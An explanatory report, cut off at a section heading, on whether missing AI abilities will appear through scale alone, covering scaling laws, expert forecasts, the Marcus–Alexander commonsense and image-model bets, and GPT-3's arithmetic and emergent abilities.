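# Will missing AI capabilities emerge with scale, without new ideas?

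## What the expectation says and what counts as a new idea

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, run on such models. In 2019 the best models could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs. By late 2026 people were using them to write software, solve open problems in mathematics and carry out tasks that take a skilled worker many hours. Over those years critics named many things the models could not do, and later models could do a fair number of them.

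Many people who expect advanced AI soon reason from this record. They think the missing abilities will arrive as the earlier ones did, through more computing power, data and training, without a new idea about how machines learn. If they are right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do almost all the mental work people can, is mainly a matter of money and engineering. But the meaning of "more training" has changed since 2019, and whether a given advance was a new idea or more of the same depends on how one defines a new idea. In this report, a gap is an ability that people have and that critics find missing in current models. A gap counts as closed when later models show the ability on both the original test and fresh variants of it.

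### From raw text to a working agent

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a March 2025 guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, explains how developers build these systems. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pretraining. The network learns things like grammar and geography without being taught them, because they help it predict the text.

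A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Human raters can supply the score by choosing which of several replies they prefer, or a program can supply it by checking the model's answer to a maths problem against the known answer. For such a problem, the model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and then an answer. If the answer is right, training makes that way of working more likely. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because single steps were so unreliable that long chains went wrong, and training has nothing to reinforce if the model never reaches the right answer.

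After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed. The model writes one token at a time, based on the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at once. Each token it writes becomes part of what it reads next, which is why it can use a chain of thought like scratch paper and why it often does better when it thinks for longer.

To act, the model also needs a harness (often called "scaffolding"), the software that controls what input the model receives, which actions it may take and what information it keeps between steps. The harness gives the model a goal, and the model writes a plan and requests an action, such as running a program. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context window. The model then revises its plan, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it. A harness can also save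 notes to a file and give them to the model the next day.

So a new ability may come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking or the harness. Much of the argument about scale is about which of these should count as scaling.

### Measuring scale

Scale here means the amount of computation, data and model size that goes into training or running a model. The usual unit of growth is the order of magnitude, a tenfold increase. A rise from one amount to another is log₁₀(new ÷ old) orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold rise is two orders of magnitude and a threefold rise is about half of one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on this unit in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), using figures from the research group Epoch AI. According to these figures, training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations,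 GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4, released in 2023, between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was between three and four orders of magnitude in four years.

Tenfold steps are the natural unit because of the form that scaling laws take. In the simplest of them, the model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation C:

error = a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−b). If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the error by about 11%, and a hundred times would cut it by about 21%. The law covers only prediction error, not which abilities appear at a given level of error, so a steady curve is weaker evidence about any particular missing ability than it looks.

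Besides buying more chips, researchers find better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation. Forecasters often convert these savings into an equivalent amount of computation and include them in "effective compute". This is reasonable for forecasting, but anyone who attributes progress to scale and means effective compute is counting a good deal of invention as scale. 80,000 Hours estimates that training computation grows more than fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, which multiply to twelvefold. Aschenbrenner put the total gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude and credited better algorithms with one or two of them.

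### Three readings

The expectation comes in at least three strengths.

- **Strict reading:** more pretraining of the same kind will close the gap. This fails if the gap stays put while pretraining grows by several orders of magnitude, or if it closes in a model whose pretraining did not change.
- **Broad reading:** more of any method already known, reinforcement learning included, will close the gap. This fails if the gap closes only through a method that nobody had when the prediction was made.
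- **Loose reading:** known methods plus routine improvements will close the gap, with no new principle of learning. This fails if the gap holds out against years of such work and then yields to a different way of learning, say one in which a model rewrites its own parameters from single experiences while in use.

The broad reading needs a date that fixes which methods count as known. A method unknown in 2019 may be standard in 2026, and someone who leaves out the date can count every past surprise as a known method, so no new idea could ever prove them wrong.

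All of the readings also need a limit on how much more computation to allow, since a defender can always reply that the next tenfold increase will be enough. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast *AGI is still 30 years away*, Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before co-founding the automation company Mechanize, thought there might be three or four orders of magnitude of training computation left before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. 80,000 Hours likewise expects bottlenecks around 2030. If a missing capability would need ten more orders of magnitude, then in practice scale will not supply it.

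### Hard cases

Five advances that everyone in the field now takes for granted show how much the evidence for the expectation depends on how one reads it. The table scores each advance as evidence for or against the expectation, with the broad reading dated to 2019.

| Advance | Strict | Broad (2019) | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Against | For | For |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Either way | Against | For |
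| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Against | For | For |
| Tool use | Against | Either way | For |
| Notes between sessions | Against | Either way | Either way |

In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, usually followed by reinforcement learning from human ratings. According to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, OpenAI's first paper on the method found that raters liked a small model trained this way as much as an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. Nobody closed that gap with more pretraining, though a defender of the strict reading may be right that two more orders of magnitude would have done it. The broad reading fits this case better, because researchers had already trained systems on human ratings by 2019.

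Chain-of-thought prompting is hard to classify. The user only asks the model to write out its steps, and no parameters change, so the ability to produce useful steps must have come from pretraining. That favours the strict reading. Yet pretrained models kept failing when they had to answer immediately, and the change in prompting, rather than more pretraining, fixed this. Aschenbrenner estimated that the technique was worth more than a tenfold increase in computation on maths and reasoning problems. It came into wide use only around 2022, so a forecaster who predicted in 2019 that known methods alone would bring progress was not counting it among those methods.

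People on both sides cite reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In 2024 OpenAI made o1 by giving this training to the base model of GPT-4o. According to 80,000 Hours, o1 answered 70% of a set of doctoral-level science questions on which GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. There had been much talk that year that progress was stalling, and the result let two groups feel vindicated: those who had said that pretraining alone would not produce strong reasoning, and those who had said that known methods would. The idea was not new, but getting it to work had taken five years. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, laid out the plan at a staff meeting in early 2019. They would train a huge generative model on all the data available, then apply reinforcement learning. The account is in Xu (许), *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, a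 Chinese report on an interview with Tworek from August 2026.

Whether tool use supplies a missing ability depends on whether the network must have the ability itself or can rely on other programs. A model that calls a calculator gets its sums right, which is enough for an employer but not for someone who wants to know whether the network itself can carry a digit. Tool use is also hard to call either a new method or more of an existing training method, because connecting one program to another is very old engineering.

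Notes between sessions raise the same difficulty more sharply. A file of notes goes a long way towards solving the problem of a model forgetting yesterday's work, but it only gives the model more to read and doesn't make it better with practice. Aschenbrenner and Tworek disagree about what kind of problem much the same weakness is. In 2024 Aschenbrenner listed the lack of long-term memory among simple handicaps awaiting a fix, while Tworek regards learning from experience as one of the last big pieces missing before AGI.

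No entry in the loose column reads "against". Either the loose reading is right, or it is too easy to satisfy, since almost any advance looks routine once people are used to it. 80,000 Hours suggests a usable line by separating new "drivers" of progress, which have come along every year or two, from fundamental advances such as deep learning or the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), which come roughly once a decade. The drivers are consistent with the loose reading. If a gap closes only after a fundamental advance, the loose reading has failed for that gap, even if the new design turns out to be simple.

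A 2021 forecast shows the double counting. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced a set of problems from high-school competitions, said that larger budgets and more parameters would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The best models then solved about 5% of the problems. A year later they solved 50%, and by 2024 more than 90%. Aschenbrenner cites this as a case of sceptics being quickly proven wrong, but on his own figures, changes made after pretraining raised GPT-4's score on MATH from about 50% to 72%, and chains of thought helped as well. The forecast was badly wrong about the speed of progress, but closer to right than its reputation suggests about the kind of progress required.

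### "Unhobbling" and the reply to it

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean removing something that holds back an ability the model already has. He distinguishes this from adding computation or using it more efficiently. His examples are training on human feedback, chains of thought, tools, scaffolding and longer context windows. He points out that a person who had to give the first answer that came to mind would also do badly at maths, even if they could reason.

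His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of METR's agent tasks. With the further training it had at release, it succeeded on 20%, and with better training, tools and scaffolding, on nearly 40%. Because the base model was the same throughout, more pretraining cannot explain the rise.

"Removing a restraint" may not explain it, though. In the 2025 podcast, Patel put the idea to Besiroglu and his co-founder Ege Erdil. Besiroglu answered with the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go. He said that five years earlier, someone could have called AlphaZero a small general intelligence that only needed unhobbling with some text and context, but that this unhobbling would not have worked. To get the new abilities, people had to rethink how they trained the models.

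Patel replied that the later steps had taken strikingly little computation. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot took about 1% more, and reasoning seemed to have taken a similarly small share. He asked why acting on a computer over long stretches should be any different. Besiroglu answered that such steps look simple in hindsight. Someone who set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of specialised chips, trillions of tokens of text, and ways to make the model fast enough to train and use, and each tenfold increase in scale would have brought new problems. He allowed that whatever unlocked long-term agency might look just as simple in three or five years, but said the years of supporting work would still have been necessary.

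This seems right as far as it goes. The amount of computation used in the last step is little guide to the amount used in everything before it, and people can say that the model already had the ability only after the last step has worked. The 1% figure is also out of date. 80,000 Hours reports that by October 2026 reinforcement learning took up the majority of training computation, and it is odd to describe most of a model's training as taking off a restraint.

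There are two counterarguments. Patel himself replied that nobody in 2015 had a base to build on, whereas now there is one, though Erdil answered that AlphaZero had also looked like a base until people tried it on mathematics. The second is that Aschenbrenner listed the remaining handicaps in advance, so hindsight does not explain his forecast. In 2024 he wrote that models could not use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, and could not work on something independently for a day. By early 2026 models routinely thought before answering, and many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful, which is sooner than Besiroglu's three to five years. Long-term memory and adaptation to a particular workplace, which were also on Aschenbrenner's list, are still in dispute.

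Besiroglu's argument is a weaker objection to the loose reading than it may appear, because most of the supporting work he describes is more chips, more data and better engineering. He and Aschenbrenner differ mainly over how much of that work remains and how long it will take.

### Where prominent people stand

The clearest defender of the broad reading is Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the view he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On this view, clever techniques matter little, and seven things matter a lot: raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. Pretraining and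 reinforcement learning each supply such an objective. Patel objected that no one had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the one for pretraining. Amodei said that Anthropic saw scores in maths contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

Amodei gave 90% odds to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He said he could be wrong if models master everything that a program can check, but that skill carries over only partly to work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

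Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That implies that no principle is missing, but it doesn't show how much routine invention he expected to need. His July 2026 remark that we are "in the singularity now" doesn't clarify his position.

The position of Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is less clear. In October 2026 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which sounds like the broad reading. But in June his laboratory published *From AGI to ASI*, a report co-written by its co-founder Shane Legg. According to AI寒武纪's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the report concludes that scaling up current methods will not be enough for AGI, and mentions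 that researchers are trying to add near-unlimited context, continual learning (lasting gains from experience after training, without loss of earlier learning) and more robust decision-making. Lerchner, another co-author, suspects a deeper barrier, which is that models recombine concepts people have already formed, so one trained only on science from before Newton would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. A later piece from the laboratory, Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026), also lists scaling and paradigm shifts as separate paths from AGI to superintelligence.

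Sutskever has moved furthest from the position people associate with him. In November 2025, by then running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said another age of research would begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he thinks more data, parameters and computation would still bring progress but would hardly repeat the leaps of the past decade, because models generalise far worse than people do. That puts him outside the broad reading, and outside the loose one if the research he has in mind finds a new principle.

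Tworek's change of mind is more telling, because it concerns the method he helped to scale. He announced his departure from OpenAI on 5 January 2026 and explained why later that month in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He had once thought that scaling reinforcement learning would lead straight to AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he now thinks AGI also needs continual learning and perception across text, images and sound, and that he still expects it by about 2029. By August he was calling the transformer the bottleneck, though he still considered large-scale reinforcement learning a necessary step. His new company, Core Automation, is looking for designs that learn while in use. Such a design would count as a new principle of learning if it changed how a model acquires knowledge, but as a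 routine improvement if it only made the same training cheaper.

Yann LeCun made the boldest claim against the strict reading. In 2022, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that no text explains what happens to an object when you push the table it stands on, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently. LeCun's example was a bad one, but that does not settle whether text is enough to learn everything else people know about the physical world. 80,000 Hours now reports that LeCun expects AGI in "several years".

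The same guide quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying in October 2025 that AI agents were slop and would take another decade to work. It also quotes him saying two months later that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Both remarks are about how useful the products were at the time and don't commit him to a view on scale.

All of these people have a financial stake in the question. Amodei and Altman raise money to buy computation, and Sutskever and Tworek raise it to look for alternatives. Researchers with smaller stakes tend to hedge. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three of them what technical failure could mean that there is still no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra said models might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or a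 training environment but never generalise beyond it. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already shows some generalisation.

The best-known survey of opinion comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, it surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The wording does not distinguish between the readings. Some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean pretraining, and others everything in use at the time, including reasoning models, which were only months old. Since then, forecasters of every kind have shortened their estimates of when AGI will arrive, but people can expect AGI sooner without changing their minds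 about how it will be achieved. Tworek, for example, expects it within about three years and thinks it needs ideas that nobody has yet made work.

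## The argument from failures that were later fixed

The best-known version of the argument from past progress comes from a dispute between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020), Marcus gave GPT-2 the openings of passages to continue. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, with no built-in knowledge of grammar, objects or time. Marcus therefore treated it as a test of the view, which he linked to John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. He granted that its prose was fluent and that it correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens. But it gave fluent English for someone from Hamburg, and when he described two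 trophies on a table and added another, it gave the total as five. He concluded that predicting words is only one part of understanding them, and thought that after so much money and data, it was time to consider other approaches.

A few months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested it in the same way for *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the prompts. The prompts were little stories about food, furniture, clothes and presents, which GPT-3 had to continue sensibly. Marcus and Davis thought the extra data had helped "only a bit" and that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2.

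They also published all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers they called flawed. They warned in the notes that these totals were "essentially meaningless", because they had written the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that a text game running on a version of GPT-3 handled well. Both sides later compared scores on these prompts anyway.

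### Alexander's retest

In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that an earlier GPT-3 had failed. It got between five and seven of the first group right, depending on how strictly one marks, and 4.5 of the second. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The new model's answer was that this was inappropriate but that the court might be lenient.

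| Prompt, shortened | Original answer | Newer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| You put two trophies on a table and add another. The total is… | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| You have a cold and can't smell. You are very thirsty, and there is a little grape juice in your cranberry juice. So you… | Drink it, and "You are now dead" (GPT-3) | Take a sip to find out whether the grape juice ruins the taste |
| Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he has one. He will… | "get a top" (GPT-3) | "like a bottom" |

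The story about Jack comes from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Both models missed the expected ending, which is that Jack will make Janet take the top back.

Alexander thought that some of the remaining errors were the fault of the prompts. Both GPT-2 and the newer model wrote that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Spanish was a reasonable guess, because English speakers from Trenton don't tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in English. When he asked for the person's most likely first language instead, the model wrote "English". Marcus and Davis had replied to this kind of defence in 2020, saying that one can often find a wording that works but cannot know beforehand which one it will be. This is a serious objection to relying on the model's answers, but a weaker one to the claim that it has the knowledge.

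The retest does not isolate the effect of size. Alexander called the newer model "bigger", but neither he nor Marcus gave its size, and Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions. That tuning is directly relevant to cases like Trenton because it teaches a model to treat a prompt as a request rather than just text to continue. The step from GPT-2 to the original GPT-3 is better evidence of the effect of size. Marcus himself has described GPT-3 as pretty much GPT-2 but bigger, and Alexander notes that GPT-3 had already solved many of the problems on the 2020 list.

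When GPT-4 came out in 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it all fifteen prompts, and it answered every one correctly. By then the prompts had been on the web for years, and Marcus and Davis had printed sensible answers beside some of them (such as tipping the dining table on its side rather than sawing through the door), so GPT-4 could have seen both question and answer in training. It did just as well on two reworded prompts, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but two variants are weak evidence that the gap has closed. GPT-4 had also had further training after pretraining, so the same confound applies.

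### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, published the day after Alexander's post, Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he and Davis had never meant any single example to prove their case. They had only borrowed access to the models, so they could try a small number of prompts and form a hunch about what was wrong. They suspected that language models lack a cognitive model of the world, a representation of things, people and causes that can be used to work out what would happen in an unfamiliar situation. A larger model has been trained on more examples of how people string words together, so it has more to match against. Marcus expected this to remove particular mistakes, but he thought larger models would still make mistakes of the same kind. He saw "zero qualitative change", and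 he added that OpenAI might have put some of the published examples into its training data.

Researchers had just found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. The first time Davis tried the phrase, he asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3 counted a few hours for the burial and nine months for a new cow to be born, then answered that the cow would be alive again in nine months.

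Davis and Marcus then reran almost the whole 2020 list. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they report that the newer model succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts (50%), up from 45% two years before. It gave fewer bizarre answers and went off topic less, but it also got some things wrong that the old model had got right. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, while the 2022 model answered five. Alexander could not have noticed such regressions because he had retested only the old model's failures.

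Their own comparison is not much firmer. With 80 prompts, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance, and they ran most of the 2020 prompts at two settings but used only one in 2022. They also marked strictly. When GPT-3 told a diner who had no spoon for his soup to ask the waiter for one, they marked the answer as a failure because it also suggested a fork. Other failures are harder to excuse. One prompt describes a photograph showing both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928, and did not recognize that no such photograph could exist.

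Marcus ended his reply by saying he would bet that he and Davis could find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data.

### What Alexander did and did not claim

Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it. He explained in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he agreed GPT-4 would have many problems, but he expected the particular mistakes people complain about to disappear within a version or two.

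Alexander's first post had acknowledged that little follows from that. He imagined people still using ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked mostly by matching keywords. If you say hello to it in the middle of an hour-long conversation, it says hello back and starts again. A critic offers this as proof that ELIZA has no real intelligence. A year later someone releases ELIZA 2.0, which detects that the conversation is already under way and asks why you are greeting it. The critic's example no longer works, but the critic is still right about ELIZA. Alexander therefore allowed that GPT might be at least one scientific revolution away from true intelligence, but he thought none of Marcus's examples showed this.

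In the second post, Alexander asked why Marcus expected the improvement to stop. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He put the human brain at a hundred trillion, a number he called irresponsible. He imagined a test containing every reasoning problem one could give a person, on which GPT-2 scored 20% and GPT-3 scored 40%, and asked what would rule out a later GPT scoring 100%. Marcus would answer that a system without a model of the world must get stuck somewhere. Alexander suspected that having such a model is a matter of degree. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and he doubted that she lacked some component that adults have. In his view, pattern-matching gets deeper as a brain or a network grows, and when it is deep enough we call it understanding. He said he was "close to 50-50" on whether this was true.

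His predictions were more cautious than the argument now attributed to him. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, there would be a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3. But he gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, even if additions such as sensors and longer context windows didn't count as one. So he thought a new idea would probably be needed.

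Marcus put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he objected that he had never claimed to prove anything, and that the failures of very large models were evidence for looking elsewhere. He put the chance that AGI would need symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and stored propositions of the kind older AI programs used, at 80%. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was only a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh. Most of the disagreement is about what can be inferred from failures that later models fixed, and the psychologist Steven Pinker sided with Marcus on this. Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the last one's blunders, and thought that even if it did, this would not show that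 GPTs were approaching AGI.

### The bet on image models

Alexander did take another bet, with a reader called Vitor. The bet was about compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a description specifies. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's newly released image generator, was bad at this. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might take human-level intelligence. Alexander expected a solution from a later system that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different".

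Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (July 2025), sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven carries a key in its beak
- a factory scene in oils, where a man looks at a cat that has a top hat on
- a desert scene as digital art, where a child rides a llama and the llama's tail has a bell on it
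- a space scene as a 3D render, where an astronaut holds a fox and the fox is wearing lipstick
- a cathedral scene as pixel art, where a farmer holds a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

After three months, Alexander declared in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had managed the cat, the llama and the basketball. He took this as some evidence for the power of simple scaling. Commenters disputed the win, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its own staff mark the pictures. They accepted only the cat. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so the farmer was a robot, and the staff did not think it looked much like a farmer. The basketball was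 supposed to be red but was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and left the bet open.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern confirmed the win |

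GPT-4o's pictures were right on the first attempt, and Alexander came to think that the strict markers had been correct about the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by luck. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, declared victory and retracted it without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

Marcus accepted the result but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that five prompts that had been public for three years were a poor test, since a company can train on them or on pictures like them. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Over four attempts, it kept getting the numbers of arms, heads and wheels wrong. He predicted that such failures would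 still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Alexander answered that GPT-4o also handled new prompts about as difficult as the original five, which addresses the worry about training on the test. He had already reported that it failed a harder prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball and a newspaper, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He thought a model that planned the picture and checked it part by part might succeed, but he left open whether that skill would come from scale or from people adding it by hand. The two men agree on most of the facts. GPT-4o could reliably combine a few elements, which DALL-E 2 could not, but it broke down as the number of elements rose.

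GPT-4o generates images by a different method from DALL-E 2, so it was not simply a larger version of it. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and cleans it up in stages until a picture appears. OpenAI has described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, and as part of the same model that holds the conversation. What Alexander predicted did happen, but not in the way he expected. OpenAI's first DALL-E had already worked piece by piece in 2021, so the case fits the broad reading, dated to 2022, better than the strict one. OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from scale.

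### The argument in steps

Surge AI summed up Alexander's position as the view that more data and computation will largely fix today's errors, in models that are bigger but not fundamentally different. That is stronger than anything he gave high odds to, but it is close to what many people now take from the record. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Many gaps that critics called fundamental have closed.
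2. Those gaps closed through scale, without new ideas. What counts as scale depends on whether one takes the strict, broad or loose reading.
3. The gaps that remain are of the same kind as the ones that closed.
4. Enough further scale is available, in chips, power, data and money, to do for the remaining gaps what earlier increases did for the old ones.

Therefore the remaining gaps will close too, and without new ideas.

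## Arithmetic, and why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Arithmetic is the easiest to study of the gaps that later models closed, because anyone can generate thousands of new problems, each with exactly one right answer. It was also central to a long dispute over whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. If they do, a model's failure at a task is weak evidence that the next, larger model will fail too.

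### GPT-3's sums

OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested the model on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random examples of each. The prompt contained fifty solved problems followed by a new one, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". The model had to answer without a calculator or written working, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically for arithmetic.

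| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of problems like 9 × (7 + 5), which combine two operations on single digits.

These figures are for the full 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions in the same way, and the five largest of the eight compare as follows.

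| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 29.2% |

Someone who had seen only the first three rows would hardly have guessed the last two.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for the three-digit test problems. It found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the model's wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to calculate. But the search covered only two ways of writing each problem, and according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models' accuracy at arithmetic closely follows how often the numbers appear in text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, which people type often, but did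 badly on other large numbers. It was probably calculating to some extent and also relying on familiar numbers.

Another cause of arithmetic errors, according to the survey, is the way models read numbers. A model's vocabulary contains some multi-digit chunks, so it splits large numbers in unpredictable places, and the ones, tens and hundreds columns don't line up. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2 trained to break numbers into single digits before working on them. It did well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, while the much larger GPT-3 did poorly. So some of the errors that seemed to come from a lack of scale came from how the numbers were formatted. Multiplication stayed hard even with the digits separated.

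### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays at the level of guessing as models grow, then rises sharply, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

Their first example is arithmetic, specifically three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The data come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, stayed near zero until about 10²³ operations, at 68 billion parameters. Since the two families began to improve at different points, the threshold doesn't depend on arithmetic alone, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower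 it. An ability that has emerged can still be weak. In OpenAI's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than one in ten three-digit problems right.

A test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is better evidence for scale than arithmetic is. GPT-3 did no better than chance when it saw one example. In 2020 OpenAI suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions as a likely remedy. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such redesign, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

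Wei and colleagues called tasks that no model could yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", and noted that the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still failed at dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. But a list of emergent abilities contains only abilities that did emerge, so it cannot show what fraction of the missing ones will.

### The "mirage" reply

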